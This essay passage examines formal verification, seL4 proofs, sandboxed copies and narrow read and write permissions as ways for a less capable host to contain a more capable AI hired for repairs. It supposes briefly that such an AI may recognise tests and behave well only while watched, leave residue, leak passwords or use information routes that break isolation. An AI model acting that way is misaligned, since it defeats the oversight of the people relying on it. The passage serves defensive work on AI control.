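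The case for this approach depends on the capability gap. Tests cover only the situations that testers think of, and a more capable AI may recognise a test or behave well until it is over. A valid proof covers every situation in its formal model, and anyone with a checker can verify it, even if only a far more capable system could have found it.

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, not the physical world. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs wouldn't make the software fail, but had no proof that the lander would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from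 50% to 40%.

Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complicated to model. To prove that a DNA sequence can't harm anyone, he says, researchers would need to simulate a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even with a good model, researchers would lack detailed enough data about the body to start the simulation. He doubts that AI will solve these problems before the threats arrive.

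According to a reply posted with his essay, he attacks a stronger claim than the proposals make. Building a synthesiser that refuses to make certain known pathogens doesn't require predicting the effect of every possible DNA sequence. The reply also quotes a more modest example, a machine with a proof that nobody can log in without the right credentials.

The reply is right about the narrower proposals, which are the ones that matter to a host checking whether anything was left behind. "This program never wrote outside that folder" is a statement about software, and seL4's developers have proved statements much like it. Dickson himself supports verifying the code of important systems.

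Dickson's last objection, that a proof only describes a design, is harder to answer. Somebody still has to show that the physical machine matches the design, with no hidden circuits or altered parts, and he expects this to require thorough and repeated physical inspection. A host has the same problem after an intervention, because a proof about seL4 doesn't help if the intervener has replaced seL4. Measured boot or Gligor and Woo's protocol could confirm which software is present, but each depends on its own assumptions about the hardware.

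In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues, among other things, that developers who accepted only verified tools would lose out to competitors who built general AI. He favours using AI to write verified software but doesn't think this can replace work on making capable AI systems safe.

Writing proofs is taking less effort, which weakens the objection that it is too slow. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes the next step of a proof. Conventional tools then repair steps that Isabelle rejects and try to finish the proof when the model gets stuck. The system proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) presents AutoReal, a smaller model for the same kind of proof, which an organisation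 can run on its own computers.

A host doesn't have to trust the AI that finds a proof, because the checker rejects invalid ones. But the models might do worse than 77.6% on new theorems. People had already stated and proved these ones, and the proofs are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. A real change also requires proving all its theorems. If it needed ten, and the system had an independent 77.6% chance of proving each, it would prove all ten only about 8% of the time. People would have to finish the remaining proofs, and they would still have to write the specification.

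### When a limit prevents the work

The owner's crashes might come from a fault in the kernel, in which case an AI that can write only to a data folder can't fix them. Let V be the value of the finished repair, L the loss if residue remains, and q the chance that the limit prevents the repair. Let p be the chance of residue without the limit and p′ the chance with it. The limit is worth its cost if

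(p − p′)L > qV

If the limit lowers the chance of residue from 20% to 2% but has a 50% chance of preventing the repair, it is worth imposing when the loss from residue would be more than about 2.8 times the value of the repair. The loss is likely to be that large for a company that stores customers' bank details, but it may not be for a hobbyist whose website can be rebuilt in an afternoon.

The owner can reduce q without giving the AI root access to the real server, for example by giving it root access to a copy that contains no real passwords or customer data and deleting the copy afterwards. The AI can then investigate freely, and only its proposed change leaves the copy. A new setting or a corrected record may be easy to review. If the change is a new kernel module, the owner must still judge code from a more capable author, but can refuse it before it runs.

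Permission to read needs limits too. An AI that can write to only one folder but read the whole disk can still leak every password stored there if it has any way to send data out. Diagnosing a crash often requires reading files across the system, so limiting what the AI can read may interfere with its work more than limiting what it can write.

### When the host has to write the limit

A less capable host must also get the restriction right. The seL4 Foundation describes the kernel's security as strong "when used correctly", which includes never giving components that should be isolated write access to each other. On a real system, access rights are spread over thousands of objects, so the developers created a language for describing the intended rights and a program that sets up the system to match. This prevents mistakes in setting up the rights, but the description itself can still be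 wrong.

While proving confidentiality for seL4, Klein and colleagues found many routes by which information could pass between components, including some that surprised people who had worked with the system for years. Most were legitimate features rather than defects in the code, and the owner has to switch them off or withhold them to keep components isolated. A host without a proof would have had no comparable way to discover these routes, and an intervener that understood the system better might have found them first.

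The host could ask a capable AI to write the policy, and a checker could confirm that the system enforces it. But no checker can confirm that the policy expresses what the host wanted. Somebody has to read it, so it should be short. Most hosts can understand and test a rule like "The AI may write to this disk and nothing else." If the work needs more, the host can add one permission at a time and work out again what the AI's data could reach.
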